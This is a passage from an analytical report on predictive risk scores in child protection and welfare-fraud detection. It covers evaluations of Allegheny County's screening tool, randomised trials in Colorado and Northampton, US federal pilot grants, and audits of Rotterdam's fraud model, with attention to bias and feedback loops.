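The county hired two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. Their first study, from 2019, found that version 1 had not significantly increased the share of children investigated. More of the children staff screened in went on to need services, and the gap in case-opening rates between Black and white children narrowed.

In their second study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the LASSO version. They compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with about 20,000 from late October 2019 to March 2021. They used abuse reports as a second comparison because the score plays no part in the decision to investigate them. If a new court practice reduced removals everywhere, it should do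 so after both kinds of report.

The screen-in rate for children in neglect reports rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of high-risk cases. The rate of removals within 180 days of a screened-in neglect report fell by 2.7 points. It also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, so the tool might account for the 1.2-point difference. Among children investigated after neglect reports, the share for whom the county opened a case fell by 8 points, but this share also fell for abuse reports.

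Like the REACH VET comparison, this one assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The COVID-19 pandemic covered about 12 of the 17 months in the later period, and the county had changed other policies along with the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate these effects. Analysts who retrained the model on the same months could not separate them either.

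Rittenhouse and colleagues ended their data in September 2019 to avoid the pandemic. They studied 79,725 neglect reports and 13,925 abuse reports. For families reported before the tool existed, they calculated the scores a later version of the model would have given, which let them compare families with similar scores before and after the launch. They asked whether the tool changed the gap between reports involving Black children and reports involving white children but no Black children.

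| Gap between Black and white children | Before the tool (percentage points) | Change with the tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all neglect reports | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removed within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The gap in screening narrowed most among high scorers, where the default applies, which suggests that the default had more effect than showing the score. This also makes other explanations less likely, such as a general change in attitudes, which would have had to affect mainly the high scores. But the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, while the narrowing among high scorers lasted.

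The result for removals, which uses abuse reports as a comparison, is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1. The published estimates are smaller than those the county quoted in 2024 from an earlier draft. The draft put the reduction in the gap at 83% for screening high scorers and 73% for removals. The final paper gives 65% and 48%, although the two versions define the removal gap differently.

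Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions also became more accurate. They count an error when staff screen out a report and a child in it is removed from home within six months. These errors fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children. Both declines were about three per 1,000 reports, which is a 22% drop for white children and an 11% drop for Black children.

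This measure is weak because, like the tool itself, it treats removal as proof of maltreatment. If staff screen in a family whose child is later removed, the measure counts one fewer error, whether or not the removal was justified. If removals are biased against Black families, the measure will overstate the danger to their children and make unequal treatment look warranted. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removals can be mistaken, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, because investigators do not see the score, so changes over time are still informative. This argument supports comparing periods better than it supports treating removal as proof of maltreatment.

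A study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) seems to contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that the tool reduced racial disparity, but both can be right because they made different comparisons. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises Cheng and colleagues as finding that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The ACLU auditors put the reduction in the screening gap at 11%. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with a hypothetical system that always followed it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared those workers with workers who had no tool. The gap could be widest if the county followed every score, narrower if workers decided alone, and narrowest if workers used the score but could override it.

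### Records that families cannot shed

Past contact with agencies raises a family's score, so an investigation can raise its later scores. *Better Together?* (2025) tested a similar model in Colorado in a randomised trial. The model's developers reported that most of its predictive power came from household members' earlier involvement with child protection.

Allegheny's score counts earlier reports even if investigators did not confirm them. Two families might have the same records and a score of 17. A neighbour calls about one of them, and the county investigates and finds nothing wrong. A year later, somebody calls about each family. The earlier report could raise the first family's score to 18, where the default is to investigate, while the second family's score stays at 17. Another investigation of the first family would leave a record even if it also found nothing.

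As with PRISM in Wales, none of this requires retraining the model, because its inputs accumulate contacts that earlier scores helped bring about. Hiding the score from investigators does not prevent this.

The ACLU and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group paid special attention in their audit to the flags that never expire, which the developers call "ever-in" variables. A stay in the county jail counts regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction. In the 2010–2014 data, 65% of households with a Black member had someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of other households. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. The county's behavioural-health data include families' use of public services but not treatment they pay for privately.

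The auditors then retrained the model without the ever-in variables. The chance that it gave a removed child a higher score than a child who was not removed fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%, so the county could drop these variables with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy probably held up because other variables carry much of the same information, which means that dropping the ever-in variables would also help families less than one might hope. Among households with five or more people on the report, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of those with a Black member and 30% of the rest. Removing the ever-in variables narrows this 17.4-point gap only to 15.6 points.

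The effect on particular families can be larger. Among households with a juvenile-probation record, retraining the tool without the probation data cut the share labeled high-risk by more than 10%. Because the tool uses the highest score in the household, one teenager's record can also determine how the county responds to a report about a younger sibling. In the auditors' example, the alleged victim is a five-year-old who scores 5, but the whole family gets the high-risk label because its 15-year-old scores 18.

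The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county had answered some of these points in 2019. It said that a score changes as the underlying records change, and that contact with services does not always raise it. Under version 1, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. State rules also required the county to delete unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, and most confirmed ones after a little over five years, and the tool could not use deleted reports.

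Deletion would break the chain for the family in the example if the second call came late enough. But it applied to child-protection reports and would not remove jail or probation records. It may also protect families less now, because Pennsylvania changed its law in 2018 to let counties keep reports in their own databases after the state deletes them. It is unclear how much the tool now uses these reports. Liu and colleagues mention reported legal scrutiny of other inputs that reveal disability.

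Some of the county's screeners shared the auditors' worry. In a survey after the launch, only half were confident that the tool could assess risk. One reason was that it could not detect when services were already improving a family's situation. For example, if a mother completes drug treatment, the model may give her treatment record more weight than her recovery.

### A national model with a similar label

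A child-welfare model in Latin America used the same choice of label but scored children without requiring a report first. Gemma Galdon Clavell's firm, Eticas, audited the model for the responsible ministry in 2019 and 2020. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the results without naming the country. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, and each month it sent local offices in pilot areas a list of those with the top 5% of scores.

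Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model was trained to predict entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had tried five possible outcomes and picked this one because the model predicted it best, not because it came closest to a violation of rights. Children were counted as not having the outcome if their case never reached the agency or the programme had no place for them. The auditors concluded that the model pointed staff towards children who resembled past cases and away from those the state had never noticed.

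In Allegheny, the comparable gap is among the reports that staff screened out, but the county had at least received a call about each of those children. The Latin American model ranked children nobody had called about, so its gap was probably larger. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That could reflect real danger within families, but it also means that the agency's contact with one child draws its attention to other children in the family.

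The developers reported that the model ranked a child who was later separated above one who was not 94% of the time. At the cut-off for alerts, it flagged 73% of the children who were later separated. Only about three children in 1,000 were separated. If the top 5% of all 3.9 million children had triggered alerts, 195,000 children would have been flagged, and about 8,500 of them, or one in 23, would later have been separated. A local office that visited everyone on its list would mostly visit families in which no separation was going to occur, and each visit could leave a new record.

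Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue for more audit funding, so they have an interest in showing what audits can find. The institutions that commissioned this audit never published it, so outsiders cannot check the figures or learn whether the ministry changed the model. Eticas assumes the model is still used to score children.

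## Randomised trials of child-protection scores in Colorado and Pennsylvania

Evaluators of the Allegheny tool had to compare one period with another, but two trials in other counties randomised when staff could see a score. One involved teams in a large Colorado county that decide which hotline reports to investigate, and the other involved supervisors of investigations in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (CSDA), whose director Rhema Vaithianathan helped to build Allegheny's tool, developed scores for both counties.

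### A score for some families and not others

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the Colorado trial in *Better Together?* (revised February 2026). Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the new reports and decide which to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for each child in some households and no scores for other households. The trial covered 4,681 children, named in 2,832 reports.

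As in Allegheny, the model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 corresponds to a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 to 14%, and a score of 20 to 48%. CSDA trained the model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, well before the county had the tool. The model does not use the current allegation, and staff could already look up nearly everything it does use. Investigators did not get the scores.

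Each household kept its assignment throughout the trial. If staff could not see a family's score at the first report, they could not see it at later reports either, so the score did not influence that family's later records. Grimon and Mills contrast this with a trial in another agency that randomised by team and day, where a family reported twice could have its score shown once and hidden once.

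Staff did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. The main results compare all families in the two groups, including those whose scores nobody looked at. Comparing only the families whose scores staff consulted could be misleading, because staff might have consulted scores mostly in difficult cases.

### Fewer hospital visits

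To measure harm independently of the agency's decisions, Grimon and Mills used inpatient and emergency-room records from the whole state. They counted visits starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor, which adds a visit without any new harm. The table gives visits per 1,000 children. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

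| Type of hospital visit | Score hidden | Change with score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Preventable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.06 |
| Deliberate injury | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

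All six measures fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index that combines the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' experiments, the researchers set out their detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial but before they received the linked records. They had not specified the combined index in advance.

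An earlier draft reported a 29% fall in injuries, and it is unclear why the figure changed. The current version excludes 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and at least one earlier draft included them. But excluding children whom the score could not have helped would normally increase the estimated benefit.

A small number of children may account for much of the result. In the group without scores, 15 children in 1,000 were in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the combined index, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the group with scores, a difference of roughly 20 children. Everyone in this worst 1% was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the extra 9 children in 1,000 had average records instead, the mean index for the group without scores would fall by at least 0.02, nearly half of the total effect.

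A concentrated effect would also make the fall in injuries easier to believe. The teams investigated about 300 children in every 1,000, with or without the score. If the score led them to redirect 60 of those investigations to different children, each redirected investigation would have to prevent more than half an injury visit, on average, to prevent 34 in total. That is implausible for a typical child, who had 0.17 injury visits over the period, but possible for a child who would otherwise have gone to hospital every few months.

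Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that harm fell especially among disadvantaged groups, but the evidence for this is weaker. Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more harm on the index than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error. They now argue from a Bayesian analysis that the score probably did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. This analysis is a more lenient reading of the same data, and it starts from the assumption that all effects between a 200% reduction and a 200% increase are equally likely.

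The results for Black children rest on only 170 children. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with below-median scores. When teams saw the score, the rates were similar. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so one decision could change a rate by four percentage points.

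### How the teams changed their choices

Children with high and low scores were about equally likely to be investigated, and this changed little when staff could see the scores. Grimon and Mills offer two reasons. The caller's allegation and the response the law requires often matter more than a family's history. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

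The score seemed to change which children the teams chose to investigate. Among children screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, though this was only marginally significant. Because the agency did not investigate these children, the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising families they could safely leave alone. Among children screened in, investigators found an existing injury in about 11% of those whose teams had the score and 6% of those whose teams did not. The investigators did not know the scores, so the difference probably wasn't just a result of looking harder.

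Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and so let teams focus more on the current allegation. The teams' notes give this some support. With the score available, notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "prior" or "new". The fall in harm came almost entirely from the roughly half of reports whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as question marks. But the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number would have prompted staff to think about family history. In that case, the exact scores, and any errors that retraining introduced into them, would matter less.

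Feedback through the label was probably weak in this county. A high score did not make an investigation more likely, so it could not lead to more removals by that route. The trial found no clear effect on removals, but it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change. As in the VHA's opioid trial, the score may have prevented serious harm without changing the outcome that the model predicts. Feedback through the inputs, as in Allegheny, is more likely, since the families the teams chose because of the score now have another investigation on record.

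### Scores for supervisors in Northampton

Allegheny hides its score from investigators so that a high one cannot make them more likely to remove a child. Northampton gave the score to the supervisors who decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated this use of the score in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Supervisors with the score also had the usual case records.

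Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors responded most strongly to the highest scores. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

The effect on a retrained model depends on the label, the outcome it is trained to predict, which is probably placement outside the home. An undated LehighValleyNews.com article, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, describes a county tool that predicts placement within a year. The chance of placement is about 1% for children in the lowest of its five risk bands and 38% for those in the highest. CSDA (2021) described the planned label more broadly, as future involvement with child welfare, when the county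 hired it to build a hotline tool. The article also concerns hotline decisions, and the supervisors in the trial may have seen scores from a different model.

### The same trial under two labels

Some invented figures show why the choice of label matters. Suppose that the highest-risk children and the rest have these outcomes over the next year:

| | Placed, score hidden | Placed, score shown | Reported again, score hidden | Reported again, score shown |
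|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk children | 20% | 25% | 30% | 24% |
| Other children | 4% | 4% | 15% | 15% |

If the score is meant to predict foster-care placement, using it makes it look more accurate. The highest-risk children are five times as likely as the others to enter foster care without the score, and more than six times as likely with it. A model retrained on the new records would raise the highest-risk children's predicted risk from 20% to 25%. If supervisors then placed even more of them in foster care, the prediction would be self-fulfilling.

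If the model is trained to predict new reports, the same decisions make the score look less accurate. The highest-risk children's chance of another report falls from twice that of the other children to 1.6 times, and a retrained model would lower their predicted risk from 30% to 24%. Supervisors might then give these children less attention, and new reports could rise again. This prediction is self-defeating, like those of the Scottish score for emergency admissions. The example assumes that the fall in new reports came mainly from the highest-risk children, as the rise in placements did.

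Neither label shows whether the extra placements were justified. Placement can reduce new reports even if the child was never in danger, because neighbours and teachers no longer see a child living at home to worry about. In the example, using the score leads to five more foster placements for every 100 children. If three of those five children would otherwise have been reported again, their placement accounts for half of the six-point fall. Services could have the opposite effect, because they bring families into contact with more professionals who must report their concerns, so the fall in Northampton is more impressive if it happened despite that contact.

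Reports were a poor guide to harm in Colorado. Repeat reports fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant, while hospital visits for injuries fell by an estimated 21%. Repeat reports from police fell by 12.5% and those from school staff rose by 7.6%, though either change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills think police reports are more reliable than school reports. If they are right, a model that gave every report equal weight could miss a real improvement in children's safety.

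### Fitting a model in each arm

A randomised trial makes it possible to measure the feedback effect directly. Analysts would take what was on record about each family before it entered the trial and fit two models of the same type. They would fit one to the families whose scores staff could not see and the other to the families whose scores were available. For a family with records x, call the two predictions f₀(x) and f₁(x). Chance alone decided which group a family joined, so f₀ estimates the risk without the score and f₁ the risk with it. The feedback effect on that family's retrained score is

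f₁(x) − f₀(x)

In the invented example, this difference for the highest-risk children is +5 percentage points if the label is placement and −6 points if it is a new report. The analysts could then score new families with both models and count how many change risk band.

Two models fitted to different families would differ a little even if the score had no effect. To estimate how much, analysts could randomly shuffle the families' group labels, refit both models, and repeat this many times. If the original models differed more than nearly all the pairs fitted to shuffled data, that would be evidence of feedback.

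Comparing an old model with a retrained one would mix feedback with drift. In Colorado, about 28% of the children scored between 16 and 20, and each had a predicted risk of at least 14%. This implies that at least 4% of all the children would be removed from their homes within two years. By the end of the trial, 2% had been removed. Part of the gap is due to shorter follow-up, but removals may also have become less common since the years covered by the training data. Either would make a retrained model's scores lower, even if nobody had looked at the original scores. A change in court practice would affect both groups in the trial, so much of its effect would cancel out of f₁ − f₀.

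Neither team appears to have fitted a separate model for each trial arm, and the Colorado data would hardly be enough to do so. Only 2% of the 4,681 children were removed, so each model would have fewer than 50 removals from which to learn the weights of several hundred inputs. The follow-up is also too short. The model predicts removal within two years, but the county made scores available for everyone when the trial ended, so no family in the comparison group went without one for more than 17 months. Analysts would have to predict removal over a shorter period, such as six months.

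A simpler version needs much less data. Analysts could keep the existing score and estimate just four numbers, a, b, c and d:

log-odds of removal = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

Here "group" is 1 for families whose scores staff could see and 0 for the others. If c and d are both zero, showing staff the score has not changed the relationship between predicted risk and removal. A positive d means removals rise more steeply with the score when staff can see it. In Northampton, placements rose at the top of the scale and changed little elsewhere, which suggests a positive d for placement. Baron and colleagues therefore measured something close to the feedback effect, although their purpose was to evaluate the score.

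### When the effect of a score fades

A score can affect later outcomes and data through decisions only if staff respond to it, and their response can change over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county in the western United States, which introduced a removal score for hotline reports in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones. The researchers found that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and made the less intrusive of two kinds of investigation more likely. It did not increase investigations of high-risk reports, and its effects weakened over time.

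This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial's. After the launch, teams screened in 48% of morning reports and 37% of afternoon ones, although the average risk score was the same. The county's timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon reports, so they can't show whether the gap already existed. The mix of cases also differed, partly because schools and hospitals tend to call at different times of day.

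The study's results on repeat reports conflict. In one comparison, 56% of children whose teams used the score were reported again within about two years, compared with 51% of other children. In a larger sample, the rate of repeat reports was 3 percentage points lower when teams used the score. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams used the score, at 0.36% compared with 0.13%, but those percentages represent about 16 and 10 children. Team leaders chose when to consult the score, so it did not necessarily cause any of these differences.

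The fading effect is harder to interpret because recorded use of the score rose over the same period. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the score or learned to disregard it, or that the model's accuracy may have declined. The first two explanations have opposite implications for retraining. Suppose teams without a score would investigate 40% of low-risk reports, and the score at first lowers this to 32% in the mornings. If staff then stop paying attention to the score, both sessions will end up at 40%. If they learn which families score low and apply this in the afternoons too, both will end up at 32%. The measured effect is zero in both cases, but in the second the score has influenced all the new records, and an analyst who treated the afternoon reports as a hold-out set would miss that influence.

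The study and the Colorado trial also reach different conclusions about whether staff should follow the score more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that a policy based on the score would have performed better than the staff did, and they suggest that agencies consider investigating high-risk reports by default. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than either the score alone or a rule that forced teams to investigate high-scoring cases. Haim and Vaithianathan judge each approach by how well it predicts removals, which the model was built to predict, while Grimon and Mills use hospital records, which were not available to the model or the staff. Hospital records are the better test of whether children are safer, but Grimon and Mills had to estimate the results of the score-only system because nobody ran it in practice.

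Researchers still know little about how staff combine a score with their own judgement. Eiermann et al. (2026), who examine this closely in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, note that it has been difficult to study and that theories of government by algorithm tend to focus more on fairness across whole populations than on the choices of individual workers. The Colorado notes help to fill this gap, but they contain only what team members thought worth recording.

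Larger comparisons suggest that the average response is small. In a 2024 study cited by Haim and Vaithianathan, Eiermann used data from 121 US counties to examine scores that staff see during investigations. Adopting these scores lowered confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only about 1%, mainly among children at lower risk. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. Haim and Vaithianathan also cite work by Parker and colleagues, who found that scores increased investigations of poorer families in some counties, while disparities shrank in others in the same state. Feedback could therefore be strong in particular places even if the national average is small.

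The fall among lower-risk children could reflect selective labels, if staff look less closely at children with low scores and so confirm less maltreatment among them. The Northampton hotline tool could have had this effect. When LehighValleyNews.com described it, supervisors ran it on every report a screener wanted to close and did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8.

### Federal support

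In March 2026, the Administration for Children and Families, which funds US states' child-welfare programmes, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief that promotes predictive risk models as more accurate and less laborious than the checklists most agencies use. The brief says that trials and other studies show the models' potential to make children safer, save staff time and reduce disparities.

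Both trials found signs that children were safer. But the Colorado score did not significantly shorten the teams' discussions, and its effects on disparities in harm were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Northampton trial in Pennsylvania found no evidence that racial disparities widened, but this does not show that they shrank.

In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot predictive models, in line with an executive order that directs it to expand their use. It said the models could keep low-risk families out of the system and get high-risk children into foster homes quickly. The Northampton trial supports the claim about high-risk children, if the extra placements were the right ones. The closest evidence for the claim about low-risk families is the morning-session study, in which the effect on those families faded.

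Ten jurisdictions won grants in August to test predictive analytics in child welfare. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year pilot that was due to start on 30 September. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. These uses will produce different kinds of feedback. For example, a model that matches children with foster homes has selective labels, because the agency sees how a placement turns out only in the home it chose.

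ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires evaluation but leaves its design to the agencies. Each applicant must describe the outcomes it expects, how it will measure them, and how it will use the results to improve the project. Neither this evaluation plan nor the monitoring requirement calls for a control group, so an agency could apparently comply by tracking outcomes before and after the launch. In *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), the Indiana Department of Child Services promises to evaluate outcomes and share lessons but does not name a method.

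ACF also plans to track the pilots alongside data from A Home for Every Child, its campaign to have at least one foster home for every child in care. This will make the models' effects harder to isolate, because every state has joined the campaign, which aims to change the numbers of foster homes and children in care whether or not a state has a model. A model that increased placements would also lower the ratio of foster homes to children in care, even if every placement protected a child.

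Applicants must explain how they will recalibrate the model when they retrain it, by re-examining the weights of its variables. They must also explain how they will set risk thresholds, check that these suit the area, and let staff override them. The monitoring requirement does not oblige them to check whether a change in the data came from acting on the score. If an agency's model is trained to predict placement and its staff respond as Northampton's supervisors did, the agency could fully meet the requirement and still give the highest-risk children higher scores at each update.

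The cheapest safeguard would be to copy the Colorado software and hide the score for a random share of households. Other states need not wait for the pilots, which will not finish until 2029. ACF already pays half of certain costs for any state that wants to build a model, and its assistant secretary, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that states can use this money now.

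## Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A welfare office usually learns that a benefit claim is wrong only if somebody checks it, whereas a child-protection agency may hear from a hospital about a child it never investigated. Rotterdam and Amsterdam built risk scores from the results of such welfare checks. Rotterdam used its score from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to re-examine. Amsterdam tried its score on new applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

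### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by a score between 0 and 1 and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to lower benefits or large repayment demands.

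The city's executive describes re-examinations more mildly, as periodic conversations with an income consultant, in a reply to a councillor's questions, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). It says that fraud investigations are separate, start only after a specific tip or signal, and have never involved an algorithm. Many of the irregularities consultants found were mistakes that needed correcting, so the label covered honest errors as well as fraud.

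The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which combines 500 decision trees. Each tree uses up to nine questions about a person and is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The 315 variables include age, gender, district, relationships, financial problems, command of Dutch and past appointments with the city. They also include caseworkers' subjective comments, some about people's appearance.

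The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a WIRED article reprinted by PS News (2023). The city had chosen some people to investigate at random and others for themed studies, such as one of all the young men on benefits in a particular neighbourhood. It investigated more people because of anonymous tips and, from 2017, because of the model's scores. The city retrained the model every year on the combined results. About half the people in the training data had some irregularity on record, compared with about 21% of those in a random sample.

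### What the reconstruction found

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, worked with WIRED to test Rotterdam's model. The city gave them the code and the model file but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It then accidentally disclosed most of that data in the source code of some charts, though the disclosed data did not include the outcomes of the investigations.

To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the reporters made copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic and scored everyone in each copy. People were 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score that high. When the reporters changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

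These tests show how the model scored people, but Braun and colleagues did not have the outcomes, so they could not check whether women with high scores had errors in their claims as often as men with the same scores. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better overall than picking people at random, and one outside expert called its performance "essentially random guessing".

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned about the model in 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* found that recipients could not tell what part the algorithm had played in their selection, and that a variable for low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. The city told the reporters that it had changed the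 variables four times but could not remove the bias. It began work on a successor but paused it in 2023.

### Past finds as a guide to future checks

The policing model by Ensign and colleagues, introduced earlier, is a version of the Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each crime already found in area A and a black ball for each one found in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

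The same process could occur in a welfare office. Suppose a city makes 100 checks a year across two districts, A and B, and one claim in five contains an error in each district. The city's records happen to start with 60 errors found in A and 40 in B, and each year it divides its checks in proportion to the errors found so far. The table shows the average result with and without the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

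| | Finds in A and B, uncorrected | A's share of next checks | Finds kept in A and B, corrected | A's share of next checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| After year 1 | 72 and 48 | 60% | 64.8 and 44.8 | 59.1% |
| After year 2 | 84 and 56 | 60% | 69.6 and 49.6 | 58.4% |
| After year 3 | 96 and 64 | 60% | 74.5 and 54.5 | 57.8% |

Without the correction, the city finds 12 errors from 60 checks in A and 8 from 40 checks in B. These errors have the same 60–40 split as the checks, so the city never learns from its records that the districts are alike. Luck can change the split in any one year, and later checks then preserve the change. If the city makes its checks one at a time, A's long-run share of the checks follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If those counts are 60 and 40, A usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of the checks,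 but if they are one error in each district, any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

The correction discards a larger share of the finds in districts that get more checks. In the first year, A gets 60% of the checks, so the city drops 60% of the finds there and keeps 4.8 on average. It drops 40% of the finds in B and also keeps 4.8 on average. Because the districts add equal numbers, A's share drifts towards half, although it would still be about 55% after ten years.

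An agency can filter its data in this way without changing its prediction software. Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, where the estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7% of the officers to the area with the higher rate. The uncorrected urn model eventually sent all the officers there, while the corrected one settled close to 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues note that an agency could instead keep every find and give less weight to those from places it visits often. In the example, this means dividing finds by checks, which gives 20% in both districts.

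With true rates of 10% and 11%, as in the earlier example, the urn can take an extremely long time to send every visit to the 11% area. If each area starts with 50 finds, a rough calculation suggests that the 11% area would need more than 100,000 finds before it got twice as many visits as the other. If the agency used only the previous year's finds, the ratio of visits would grow by a tenth each year and pass two to one in the eighth year. Retraining only on recent data, which helps with ordinary drift, therefore makes this kind of feedback much faster.

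Outside reports, such as tips from neighbours, weaken the effect more when they make up a larger share of the data. With the same two rates, the 10% area should get 47.6% of the visits. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46.4% if reports make up half of the data, 37.6% if they make up a tenth, and none if there are no reports. The formula assumes that people report problems in proportion to how often they occur. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if reports or discoveries do not match the true rates, and neighbours may well be more willing to report some households than others.

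### Clean checks in Rotterdam's records

Rotterdam's model was less prone to this feedback loop than a system that counts only detected errors, because its training data also included investigations that found nothing wrong. Extra checks on a group added cases both with and without errors, so they did not automatically raise the group's recorded error rate.

The mix of selection methods could still mislead the model. Braun and colleagues describe a hypothetical city where tips uncover more fraud than themed studies and more often concern women. Suppose that women and men make errors equally often, that checks after a tip find an error 60% of the time, and that other checks find one 20% of the time. The city checks 500 women, 300 of them after tips, and 500 men, 100 of them after tips. It records errors for 44% of the women and 28% of the men, and a model trained on these records rates women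 as riskier.

If the city then uses the model to select 500 more women for checks and finds errors in the usual 20%, the women's recorded rate falls to 32%. Another 500 checks bring it down to 28%, the same as the men's. Acting on the score therefore corrects the mistake in this case, but it subjects 1,000 more women to checks. When the model underestimates a group's risk, selective labels let the error persist, because officials rarely check that group's claims.

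Rotterdam's training data greatly underrepresented people under 27. They made up 6.9% of the city's benefit recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but the actual set had only 52. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and the model gave younger people higher scores, so its strongest pattern relied on very few examples at the youngest ages.

The gap is also hard to explain, because if earlier versions of the model had rated young people as highly as this one, officials would have investigated many of them and the yearly retraining would have added their records. Earlier versions may have ranked them lower, since about 30% of the variables changed between the 2017–2018 model and the 2020–2021 one. Three years of selections by the model would account for only 3,000 to 4,500 of the 12,707 records. Feedback in Rotterdam was possible, but nobody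 has measured it, and much of the bias could have come from investigations that people chose without the model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

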